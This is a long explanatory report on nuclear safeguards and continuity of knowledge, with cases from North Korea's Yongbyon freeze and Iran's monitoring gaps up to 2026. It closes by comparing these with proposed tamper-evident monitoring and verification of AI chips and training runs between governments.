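Abushady recalled that North Korean staff covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while the inspectors watched. About a hundred officials and workers were present as the equipment came down. The inspectors took home the cut metal seals, along with the tapes and memory cards from all 15 cameras, so the Agency kept its record up to the day of the breach.

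ElBaradei's inspectors at Yongbyon told him about the first cut seals the same day. The Agency also announced the breach at the pond on the day it happened, in another press release (IAEA, 2002).

Inspectors' knowledge of the fuel became less certain almost at once. According to the US broadcaster PBS NewsHour (2002), by 24 December an IAEA spokesman could not say whether anyone had disturbed the rods that had been under seal. People at the site could still notice large movements. Two days later, the IAEA reported that North Korea had moved about 1,000 fresh rods to the reactor, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002). After the inspectors left, the Agency had neither instruments nor people there.

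North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective 11 January 2003. The Board of Governors referred the matter to the Security Council on 12 February. In April the Council expressed "concern" and said it would keep following developments. When the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited Yongbyon in January 2004, the reactor was running and the pond was empty.

### Opposing verdicts on the freeze

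The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* credits the deal with temporarily freezing North Korea's plutonium production. The physical effect was substantial. Hecker estimated in 2004 that the small reactor was producing about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year. Eight years at that rate would have come to

8 × 6 = 48 kg

or six significant quantities, in addition to the plutonium in the canned rods. This leaves out the two larger reactors, which the US defence secretary had expected North Korea to finish in 1995 and 1996.

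According to GAO's summary of their arguments, critics objected that the agreement let North Korea renegotiate its treaty obligations and postpone questions about its past for years. They thought this rewarded a violation and weakened the IAEA's authority. US officials replied that North Korea would not give way on the delay, and that the freeze went further than the NPT, which allows a state to separate plutonium under safeguards. They also argued that if North Korea left the deal early, it would have gained little beyond some oil and technical help.

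The officials were largely right about the light-water reactors. The builders poured the first reactor's concrete only in August 2002, and its first key nuclear components were not due until 2005. But the oil had become expensive, at over $100 million a year, according to an earlier edition of the same Congressional Research Service (2002) brief. North Korea also still had the spent fuel, in cans that had protected it from corrosion, close to a plant that could extract the plutonium. The Agreed Framework left the fuel there until a later stage that was never reached, so it would have stayed there even with better seals.

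The agreement's terms were also the main reason the plutonium question stayed unresolved. The 1994 unloading of the reactor had already destroyed some of the evidence, and the negotiators then allowed North Korea to postpone access to much of the rest. The amount in dispute mattered because North Korea had declared 90 grams, about one ninetieth of a significant quantity, while US intelligence had concluded that the country had probably made at least one weapon. The IAEA could neither confirm nor rule this out.

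North Korea's safeguards agreement required it to declare any enrichment plant, so the Agreed Framework did not make a secret one legal. But the freeze applied to named facilities for producing plutonium, and its monitoring was not designed to find an enrichment plant elsewhere, outside the view of the cameras at Yongbyon. North Korea revealed in November 2010 that it had been pursuing enrichment, according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011). That disclosure does not establish how far the work had got by 2002.

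The monitoring also had weaknesses. Inspectors could not rule out tampering with the waste tanks, and for almost four years they had no continuous record of the mixer-settler motors. Their list of reactor parts was incomplete. Most of these gaps resulted from North Korean refusals, and none gives good reason to think that the small reactor ran or that anyone reprocessed the canned fuel during the freeze. A senior US official told GAO in 1997 that there was "no real problem" in monitoring the freeze in the short term, though he worried about the loss of historical evidence.

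The quick detection in December 2002 is only limited evidence of the system's quality, because North Korea gave nine days' notice and cut the seals with inspectors nearby. The episode did not test whether inspectors would have caught a secret restart. Seals, cameras and resident inspectors would have made secret activity at the reactor or the spent fuel pond very risky. A short run of the reprocessing plant's mixer-settlers before 1998 would have been much easier to hide.

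### A second round, 2007 to 2009

Inspectors returned in July 2007, nine months after North Korea's first nuclear test, under an agreement from six-country talks. Within three days, they confirmed that North Korea had shut down the same five facilities. They again used seals, cameras and photographs, and added radiation monitors. This time North Korea agreed to give them access to any location at the reactor, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant.

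The inspectors could see some of what had changed while they were away. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) lists new equipment at the reprocessing plant for stripping the cladding from fuel rods and turning plutonium oxide into metal. North Korean staff said further work on the metal had taken place elsewhere. The material at the plant now consisted of uranium solutions and waste. The new seals could preserve knowledge of this material but could not account for the plutonium from the 8,000 rods.

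North Korea also began disabling the facilities under American supervision. Hecker inspected the work in February 2008 and found excellent cooperation between the North Korean and American teams, although low water and poor water chemistry in the cooling pool had delayed the removal of fuel from the reactor (Hecker 2011).

The second round ended in stages. In September 2008, at North Korea's request, the IAEA removed its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant, and North Korea barred inspectors from returning there. In April 2009, North Korea stopped all cooperation, and the inspectors removed their remaining equipment and left on the 16th. Open Nuclear Network (2026), a research organisation, reports that North Korea's nuclear facilities have since operated and expanded with almost no independent access. Analysts now study them largely through satellite images, published documents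 and the recollections of former inspectors.

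## Losing and restoring continuity of knowledge

North Korea ended all monitoring of its declared plants within ten days, but most losses of continuity of knowledge are much smaller. A camera fails, a forklift snags a seal, or a power cut erases a night of data. Inspectors can usually repair such losses, but others are permanent. Whether a loss is permanent does not always depend on the length of the gap. Inspectors can recount material that only sat in a store during the gap, but if a factory was working, they have to reconstruct what it made.

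### Degrees of loss

| Degree | Example | What inspectors still know | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault with other evidence | a camera stops for six hours, but the seals are intact | the containers stayed closed | check the seals and find the cause of the fault |
| Unexplained gap | a seal is broken, and no camera covers that night | what the container held before the gap | identify and measure the contents again |
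| Break across a site | inspectors leave and no data reach them | what the site held on the last monitored day | a new declaration and a new inventory of everything |

The seriousness of a gap depends on what someone could have done during it. A six-hour gap in the camera record is minor if a crane crew needs twelve hours to remove a cask, but serious in a plutonium store, where a person could carry out a can in a minute.

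Evidence that doesn't reach inspectors on time may still exist as signed recordings at the plant. Inspectors can close the gap in their knowledge when they obtain these recordings, as they did at Chornobyl in 2022.

### From an anomaly to a report

When containment or surveillance equipment fails, inspectors first try to find out why and ask the operator for an explanation. A power cut recorded in the plant's log at the time of the failure is a plausible explanation, but the operator could have caused it deliberately. Inspectors then look for other evidence that covers the gap in monitoring, such as a second seal or a radiation detector at the only exit.

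If there is none, they measure the material again and have reason to measure more of it than usual. In the earlier example of a store with 200 containers, the number of measurements would go back up from 11 to 88.

Under the model safeguards agreement, the state must send the Agency a special report without delay if an incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the Agency can ask for a special inspection, which may go beyond the places and information open to routine inspectors.

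If these efforts fail, the Agency reports what it could not establish. In the yearly safeguards report, the Director General draws no conclusion about the material. The Board of Governors can find that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", which is not an accusation that the state diverted material. The Board can also find a state in non-compliance with its agreement. Under the Agency's Statute, it must then report that finding to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

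### Stocks and production

Suppose the cameras fail in a store holding 50 cylinders of enriched uranium, and inspectors return three months later. If they find all 50 cylinders and their measurements match the old records, they again know how much uranium is there, although someone could have borrowed a cylinder and returned it. The length of the gap then matters little, because inspectors would need the same count and measurements after three years.

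Production is harder to check, because the products may be anywhere. Suppose a workshop makes rotors, the spinning tubes inside the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and nobody monitors it for 52 months. According to the operator's records, it made 40 a month, or 2,080 in all. Inspectors count 1,900 rotors in plants and stores and see the scrap from another 180, so the records balance. But the workshop had enough machines and raw material to make 60 a month, or 3,120. The number of rotors that could be hidden is therefore

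3,120 − 1,900 − 180 = 1,040

To reduce this number, inspectors have to narrow their estimate of production, because even a more careful count would include only the rotors they find. They can use suppliers' invoices, electricity bills, machine logs, wear on the tools and interviews with staff. If this evidence showed that the workshop could not have made more than 45 rotors a month, the number would fall to 260. An operator who wanted to deceive the inspectors would have to make all this evidence consistent.

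Enrichment leaves better traces than metalwork. Every enrichment plant also produces depleted uranium, known as tails, and the uranium-235 that goes into the plant must equal the uranium-235 that comes out. Suppose a plant enriched natural uranium (0.711 per cent uranium-235) to 4 per cent, and inspectors find 10,000 kilograms of tails at 0.3 per cent. The plant's output was then

10,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.711) ≈ 1,250 kg

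Inspectors can use a plant's tails to calculate how much enriched uranium it produced only if they have found all the tails. An operator who had hidden a tenth of the original tails could also hide a tenth of the product. Particles on the equipment can show how highly the plant enriched uranium, but not how much it produced.

### Setting a new baseline

To set a new baseline, the state first declares what it has and where. Inspectors check the plant against its design, then identify, count and measure the material. They should seal each part of the site as soon as they have measured it. If they measured one hall in March and another in April without sealing the first, the operator could move cylinders from the first to the second and have them counted twice.

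The new baseline is reliable evidence of what inspectors found, but much weaker evidence that nothing else exists. In the rotor example, even ten years of perfect monitoring from now on would leave up to 1,040 rotors unexplained, minus any that had broken in the meantime. Each further month without monitoring would have added 20, the difference between the lowest and highest plausible monthly output.

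Inspectors can partly compensate for lost continuity of knowledge by looking for places where someone could use hidden centrifuge rotors, which requires access well beyond the declared workshop. Governments may also make a political judgement to accept the remaining uncertainty.

### Iran's centrifuges, 2021 to 2025

In Iran, the Agency lost continuity of knowledge for centrifuge production more than four years before it did for enriched uranium. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers, Iran had accepted cameras and inspectors at the workshops that made centrifuge parts. This went beyond ordinary safeguards, which cover nuclear material and the facilities that handle it, because a centrifuge rotor contains no uranium when it leaves the workshop.

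The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring under the deal, stopped applying its additional protocol and stopped sending the Agency early designs of new facilities. At first it let the cameras run but withheld the recordings from the Agency, offering to release them if the United States lifted sanctions. If Iran had released a complete set of recordings that year, inspectors could have closed most of the gap in their knowledge.

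In June 2021 an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, and destroyed one of its cameras, whose recordings then went missing. That September, Grossi told the Board that confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "recently significantly further declined", according to the conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group. Iran had just agreed to let inspectors service the equipment, but in November Grossi complained that they still could not enter the Karaj workshop, according to The Jerusalem Post.

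In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021), Albright, Burkhard and Stricker concluded from the Agency's November report that inspectors had become less able to detect the diversion of assets to undeclared facilities.

In June 2022, after the Board had criticised Iran over unexplained traces of uranium, Iran removed 27 cameras that the Agency had installed under the JCPOA. Iran had already been withholding recordings, but now much of the work was not recorded at all. About 40 cameras for ordinary safeguards remained, and inspectors visiting the enrichment plants could still count the installed centrifuges and measure the uranium. But they could not establish how many other centrifuges Iran had made.

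### Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The Agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and then withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June, Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Less than 5 per cent of this, 440.9 kilograms, was enriched up to 60 per cent, but it made up most of the significant quantities:

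440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

By comparison, the 6,024.4 kilograms enriched up to 5 per cent amounted to about four.

Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium. The estimate for the other 8.0 depends on Iran's declarations and the past operating records of its plants. Those 8.0 kilograms contain at most 4.8 kilograms of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the estimate of the total was good for that date. The Agency should check such material every month, but by the Board's meeting in November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months.

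Inspectors did return to other sites. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium. The record of access below comes mainly from the June report and the one before it, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026).

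| Period | Where inspectors went |
|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | Bushehr nuclear power plant |
| October and November 2025 | Bushehr and four facilities in Tehran |
| Mid-November 2025 to late January 2026 | four more unaffected facilities |
| 14 and 15 February 2026 | the Karaj waste store and a small location in Tehran |
| 28 February to the end of May 2026 | nowhere |
| 1 to 3 June 2026 | Bushehr |
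| 12 to 15 September 2026 | Bushehr |

Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, nine of which were affected by the attacks of June 2025. By 27 February 2026, inspectors had visited all the unaffected facilities except a power station that was in the early stages of construction and held no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the nine affected facilities. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the Agency stopped all its field work there. Since then it has inspected only Bushehr.

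The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only facility inspected since June 2025, but inspectors also visited other sites in late 2025 and early 2026. Continuity of knowledge is easier to recover at those sites because inspectors have a recent baseline, whereas their last baseline at the bombed facilities dates from before the war.

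One of the nine is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that has no baseline. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had to cancel their first visit when the attacks began the next day. The Associated Press reported that, as of November 2026, the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

Nothing had changed at the bombed sites when the Board met that month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had not explained what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, and that Grossi told the Board Bushehr was the only site inspected in the previous quarter.

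### The dispute over access

The Agency holds that Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. In February 2026 Iran wrote that removing the threats against it would create the conditions for further cooperation. Grossi replied that the cooperation required by the agreement could not depend on eliminating "perceived threats". Farrey (2026), speaking for France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections but said that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out.

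Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, called safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible". He pointed out that the Agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons, and he attributed the loss of continuity of knowledge directly to the war. Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet, reports in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that he said in November that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect.

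Najafi also relies on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 allows a state to suspend a treaty while the destruction of something indispensable makes it temporarily impossible to perform. Article 62 concerns an unforeseen change of circumstances that radically transforms what a state still has to do. Yet Najafi insists that Iran has not suspended its obligations and is unable to perform them.

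His case is strongest for collapsed tunnels, where rubble and unexploded bombs could kill inspectors. It is weaker for written reports, which Iran could deliver without anyone entering a tunnel. The Agency also offered to examine the design of the Isfahan enrichment plant at an office in Tehran. Still, a report listing the uranium's locations could help someone bomb or seize it. In November 2025 the Board had asked for reports that include those locations, and the United States, which had bombed Iranian facilities, sits on the Board. Iran has also complained to the Agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Keeping the report from the Board might partly address this concern, but Iran would have to trust the Agency to protect it.

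The attacks caused the break in continuity of knowledge in June 2025, as Iran says. But they do not fully explain its length, since Iran admitted inspectors to a dozen other facilities that winter but sent no report on the bombed ones. Najafi also argued that the Agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" in Iran. But inspectors could not detect a diversion without access, so the absence of a reported diversion since June 2025 is hardly evidence either way.

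In a resolution of 10 June 2026, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (IAEA, 2026), the Board repeated that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It called on Iran to provide complete information on its material and facilities, and all the access needed to check that information. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China, which have vetoes, opposed the decision.

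The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, because Iran had not cooperated over undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations. Even full access to the bombed facilities would therefore leave the original dispute unresolved. The same article wrongly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to the lack of access after the attacks.

### What recovery would require

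Iran would first have to report on its uranium and update the design information for the damaged facilities. Iran and the IAEA would then have to agree on safe routes into them. Inspectors should verify the highly enriched uranium first, because it needs the least further enrichment for a weapon. They would identify and measure each cylinder, compare it with the records from before the attacks and seal it immediately.

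Suppose inspectors found 400.0 of the 440.9 kilograms. The missing 40.9 kilograms would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, just under one significant quantity. Iran might say that bombs had burst some of the cylinders. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves a solid uranium compound, which inspectors could look for in the dust and rubble. Finding it would support Iran's explanation, but it would be much harder to establish from scattered dust whether 5 kilograms had leaked or 40.

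After such an attack, inspectors have to count the remaining stock and estimate losses that nobody recorded. They would face the same problem with the low-enriched uranium, which also matters because someone could enrich it further at a hidden plant.

To account for the centrifuges, Iran would have to provide its production records since February 2021 and any recordings it still has. The attacks have made this harder as well. If a destroyed hall once contained 1,000 centrifuges and inspectors can identify the remains of 700, the other 300 may be under the rubble, or someone may have removed them before the attack. Inspectors would also need access to places that Iran has not declared as nuclear facilities, which is what the additional protocol provides.

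In November 2026 the Agency encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return. One possibility is to put seals and cameras on the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels before measuring what is inside. This would leave the past 17 months unexplained, but it would stop the gap in knowledge from growing at that site.

### Satellite images as a substitute

The Agency has followed the bombed sites in commercial satellite images, which are good evidence of large changes to buildings. In March 2026, for example, they showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant. Images can also help inspectors decide where to request access. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the undisclosed enrichment plant inside the tunnel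 complex at Isfahan. It also identifies a tunnel complex known as Pickaxe Mountain as a possible site for rebuilding the centrifuge programme.

The images are much weaker evidence about uranium. By early February 2026, the Agency had observed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent. The Agency asked to verify the material there, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been attacked. The vehicles might have been removing cylinders, clearing rubble or delivering cement. The Agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow, but could not confirm what it was for without access to the sites.

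Satellite images can also miss short events. If a truck stands at an entrance for two hours and a satellite takes one picture a day, the chance of photographing the truck is about 2 in 24, or 8 per cent, even if the truck is as likely to come by day as by night and the sky is always clear. More frequent pictures would raise the chance but would still not show the truck's load.

Images would be more useful if rubble had buried every entrance to a tunnel. Digging one out would leave marks for days or weeks, so a daily image would probably reveal it, and the rubble would serve as a crude seal. Inspectors would still need to know that there was no other way out and the uranium was inside when the entrances collapsed. At Isfahan they have verified neither, and the traffic at the entrance makes it harder to assume that the tunnels stayed closed.

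## Tamper-evident monitoring of AI hardware

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Since 2023, researchers have proposed monitoring these chips in ways partly modelled on nuclear safeguards, so that rival governments could check each other's compliance with AI rules. One such rule might require outside approval for any training run above a certain size.

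Inspectors would have to establish where the advanced chips are, whether anyone has altered them, and what large computations they have run. Seals, cameras and counts help with the first two, as they do with casks. Computations are harder to verify, because a permitted and a prohibited training run can use the same chips in the same building. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that no physical traces at a data centre would distinguish the two, whereas inspectors can measure how highly a plant has enriched its uranium.

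### The first detailed proposals

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system based on a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model does. At random moments, a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would copy the weights in the chip's memory and store a hash of them, the same kind of short fingerprint that safeguards cameras sign. The chip's owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Governments would maintain a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory.

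Inspectors would pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the weight hashes stored on them. For each hash, the owner would have to produce a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights, and inspectors would re-run short segments to test whether the transcript was genuine. Evidence from one chip can be enough to detect a whole training run, so inspectors need to examine only a small share of the chips.

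Suppose a country has a million chips, and 10,000 of them spend 30 days on a run that has already passed the permitted size. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, the chance that it makes at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent. A chip picked at random then has a 0.95 per cent chance of holding evidence. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors need to examine

log(0.10) ÷ log(1 − 0.0095) ≈ 242 chips

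that month. Shavit applied the same reasoning to a future world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. To catch any run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips each, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes a reliable way to recognise false transcripts, which Shavit left as an open problem.

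*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concentrates on accounting for chips. The proposed methods are unique identifiers, cameras in factories and data centres, random checks of serial numbers, comparison of buildings with their declared design, and supervised destruction of old chips. All have close nuclear equivalents. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against keeping many chips at undeclared locations, and three against tampering at declared ones. Chips suit this kind of accounting because, like casks, they are items that inspectors can count exactly.

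### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Because of this smuggling, location is the first part of chip monitoring that lawmakers have considered.

Modern AI chips hold a unique cryptographic key, which makes a remote check possible. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most

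200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km

away. Slow network equipment makes the chip seem further away than it is, so the result is an upper limit, and several servers can narrow the area. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. Strictly, the reply shows where the key is, so the check is only as good as the chip's protection of its key.

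Manufacturers could add automatic checks of this kind through a firmware update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such tracking as highly feasible and estimates it would take two to four years.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of check on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and legislators are negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from the Act becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" for these chips. Either location signals or "periodic on-site audits" would qualify.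 Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. The IAEA uses unannounced and random visits for this reason, which supports the objection.

The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip was computing.

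### Six layers, enclosures and power sensors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier proposals to cover what chips compute. It describes six layers of verification for rules on using thousands of chips over several months.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | the chip's own record of its activity | states may not trust the chip's suppliers |
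| Network taps | data passing between chips | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | power use and similar measurements | analysis needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | reports from staff | depends on how many accomplices there are, and how loyal |
| Interviews | answers from staff | some people can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | human sources and intercepted signals | other states cannot easily check it |

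Baker and colleagues consider the layers largely independent, and each could in principle verify compliance by itself. The layers are less independent than they appear in the table. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, and a workforce loyal enough to produce no whistleblowers would probably also reveal little in interviews. As with dual C/S, one shared cause could defeat two layers. Baker and colleagues expect the three technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The other three could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how effective they would be.

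*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, which puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. This processor can inspect everything that enters or leaves the chip, sign statements about it and, if the parties wish, enforce rules. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the processor erases its keys, as the IAEA's electronic seals do. It could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. Nuclear safeguards have no equivalent to this last step, because plutonium can't be designed to become unusable when someone opens its container.

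If an enclosure disabled its chip whenever it detected tampering, the owner would lose a working chip with each false alarm. A data centre with 100,000 such enclosures, each with a one in 1,000 chance a year of triggering by accident, would lose about 100 chips a year. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests an enclosure that shows tampering but leaves the chip working, for places where inspectors can visit and misuse need not be stopped at once. The enclosure could surround one chip, a tray or a whole rack.

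Heat is a problem for all these designs. AI chips give off much more heat than ordinary processors, and an enclosure has to release it without creating an opening for tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that adapting existing enclosures may take substantial work.

Sensors outside the chip avoid this problem. In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reported measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 during training, during non-AI work and while running a trained model to answer requests. Some recordings included training hidden inside work declared as answering requests. The IAEA used a similar idea at Yongbyon, where sensors recorded when the motors in the reprocessing plant ran but not what passed through the machines. The bench test on one chip is an early step, because a data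 centre has thousands of chips doing different work at once.

### A scheme in seven steps

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that two hostile governments could add to existing data centres. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, and Cankaya invites specialists to find its mistakes. It leaves out how to set the system up, but combined with Shavit's directory and chip inspections, it would work like this:

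1. Governments register each chip at the factory and update the entry whenever the chip changes hands.
2. The owner installs the chips in a closed unit whose links to the outside all pass through monitoring devices. Cameras, sensors or guards watch who enters and what they touch. Inspectors can add seals to racks and equipment.
3. On each link, a network tap, a simple device that runs no software, calculates hashes of all the traffic. The signed hashes go to both governments, while the traffic itself stays on site.
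4. The owner stores the traffic and lists which computation each part of it belongs to.
5. The inspecting government later picks hashes at random. The owner has to feed the matching data into an isolated group of computers at the site.
6. Those computers check the data against the hashes and re-run the computation. Each government has its own machine there, and only a result on which both machines agree leaves the site.
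7. Inspectors visit at random to compare serial numbers with the register, examine seals and cables, and take some components to a laboratory.

Random selection keeps the re-running affordable. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes. Suppose the owner used 500 of them for a prohibited computation and described them falsely. If inspectors re-run 200 minutes chosen at random, and a re-run always exposes a false description, the chance of missing the violation is

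(1 − 500/43,200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.7 per cent

although they have repeated less than half of 1 per cent of the month's work. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These are targets, since nobody has built the complete system.

Storage would be a large part of the task. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters of chips and the outside world. If traffic on such a link averaged 40 gigabytes a second, the owner would have to store about 3.5 petabytes a day, or 311 petabytes over 90 days, unless they could reproduce the traffic on demand.

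### From a sealed drum to a working rack

The five premises behind the sealed drum of uranium apply to this scheme as well, but each is harder to establish.

| Premise | For a monitored rack | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The starting point was right | the register lists every chip, and each was unaltered when installed | many older chips were never registered |
| Nothing is uncovered | all data pass through a tap | inspectors have to find every cable and rule out radio links |
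| Tampering leaves a trace | opening a rack or altering a chip leaves evidence | enclosures are not yet adapted to hot AI chips |
| The monitors are genuine | taps and logs are those that inspectors approved | each side distrusts the other's electronics |
| The record is complete and reviewed | the owner has kept the data, and inspectors have tested a sample | the volume is huge, and re-runs may not match exactly |

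As in nuclear safeguards, inspectors would first establish where the chips are and then monitor them. That would be nearly enough for a drum of uranium, but a sealed rack of chips keeps computing, which makes it more like an enrichment plant than a storage site. An intact seal is evidence that nobody changed the hardware, but it doesn't show what the hardware computed.

Racks also need frequent repair. If a data centre had 100,000 chips and 5 per cent needed attention each year, technicians would open racks 5,000 times a year, or about 14 times a day. That single data centre would have about a fifth as many openings to explain as the IAEA has seals to verify worldwide. Electronic seals and cameras could record each opening, but inspectors would still have to check each replacement chip and account for the one it replaced.

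If the record fails, inspectors can't measure a past computation as they would re-measure a drum. They can calculate its maximum size, much as they can limit the number of undeclared centrifuge rotors from a workshop's capacity. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, then 100,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in

10²⁵ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

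A six-hour gap would therefore be too short for a complete run of that size, but a weekend would be more than long enough. This calculation gives rules on large training runs something like a timeliness goal. It is much less useful for a ban on particular uses of a model, because a few minutes may be enough to violate the ban.

The consequences of a missed training run are also harder to contain than those of eight kilograms of missing plutonium, which cannot be copied. Shavit notes that once someone has trained a prohibited model, they can copy its weights undetectably and use them on consumer hardware.

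If monitoring of AI hardware lapses but the data and settings survive, inspectors can repeat parts of the computation months later. Nuclear inspectors rarely have a comparable way to recover lost knowledge. The repeated result may differ slightly even when the owner is honest, because chips round off numbers and may add them in a different order each time. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010, and such differences grow over a long run.

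*OVIG* (2026) deals with this by comparing the gradients (the corrections that training makes to the weights at each step) and accepting differences within a limit set by experiment. Setting the limit involves the same compromise as matching an ageing seal to its photograph. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick tests of a model's behaviour with occasional re-running. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the method added little work for the trainer. It was meant mainly to let researchers check one another's published results, and a government hiding a much larger run would be a harder test.

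### Baker's comparison with nuclear verification

Baker argues that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules would be no greater than those nuclear arms control has already managed. Baker takes the objections that states raised in nuclear negotiations and looks for a precedent for each.

- *Secrecy:* almost all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
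- *Cost:* suppose the world had 2.5 billion AI chips, and a serious violation needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips annually. By Baker's rough count, the IAEA already examines about 165,000 seals and other items a year.
- *Lost production:* interruptions to data centres would cost about 0.006 per cent of the world's economic output, compared with 0.002 per cent for nuclear inspections.
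- *Law and custom:* safeguards began with research reactors and expanded over decades, so an AI system could also start small.

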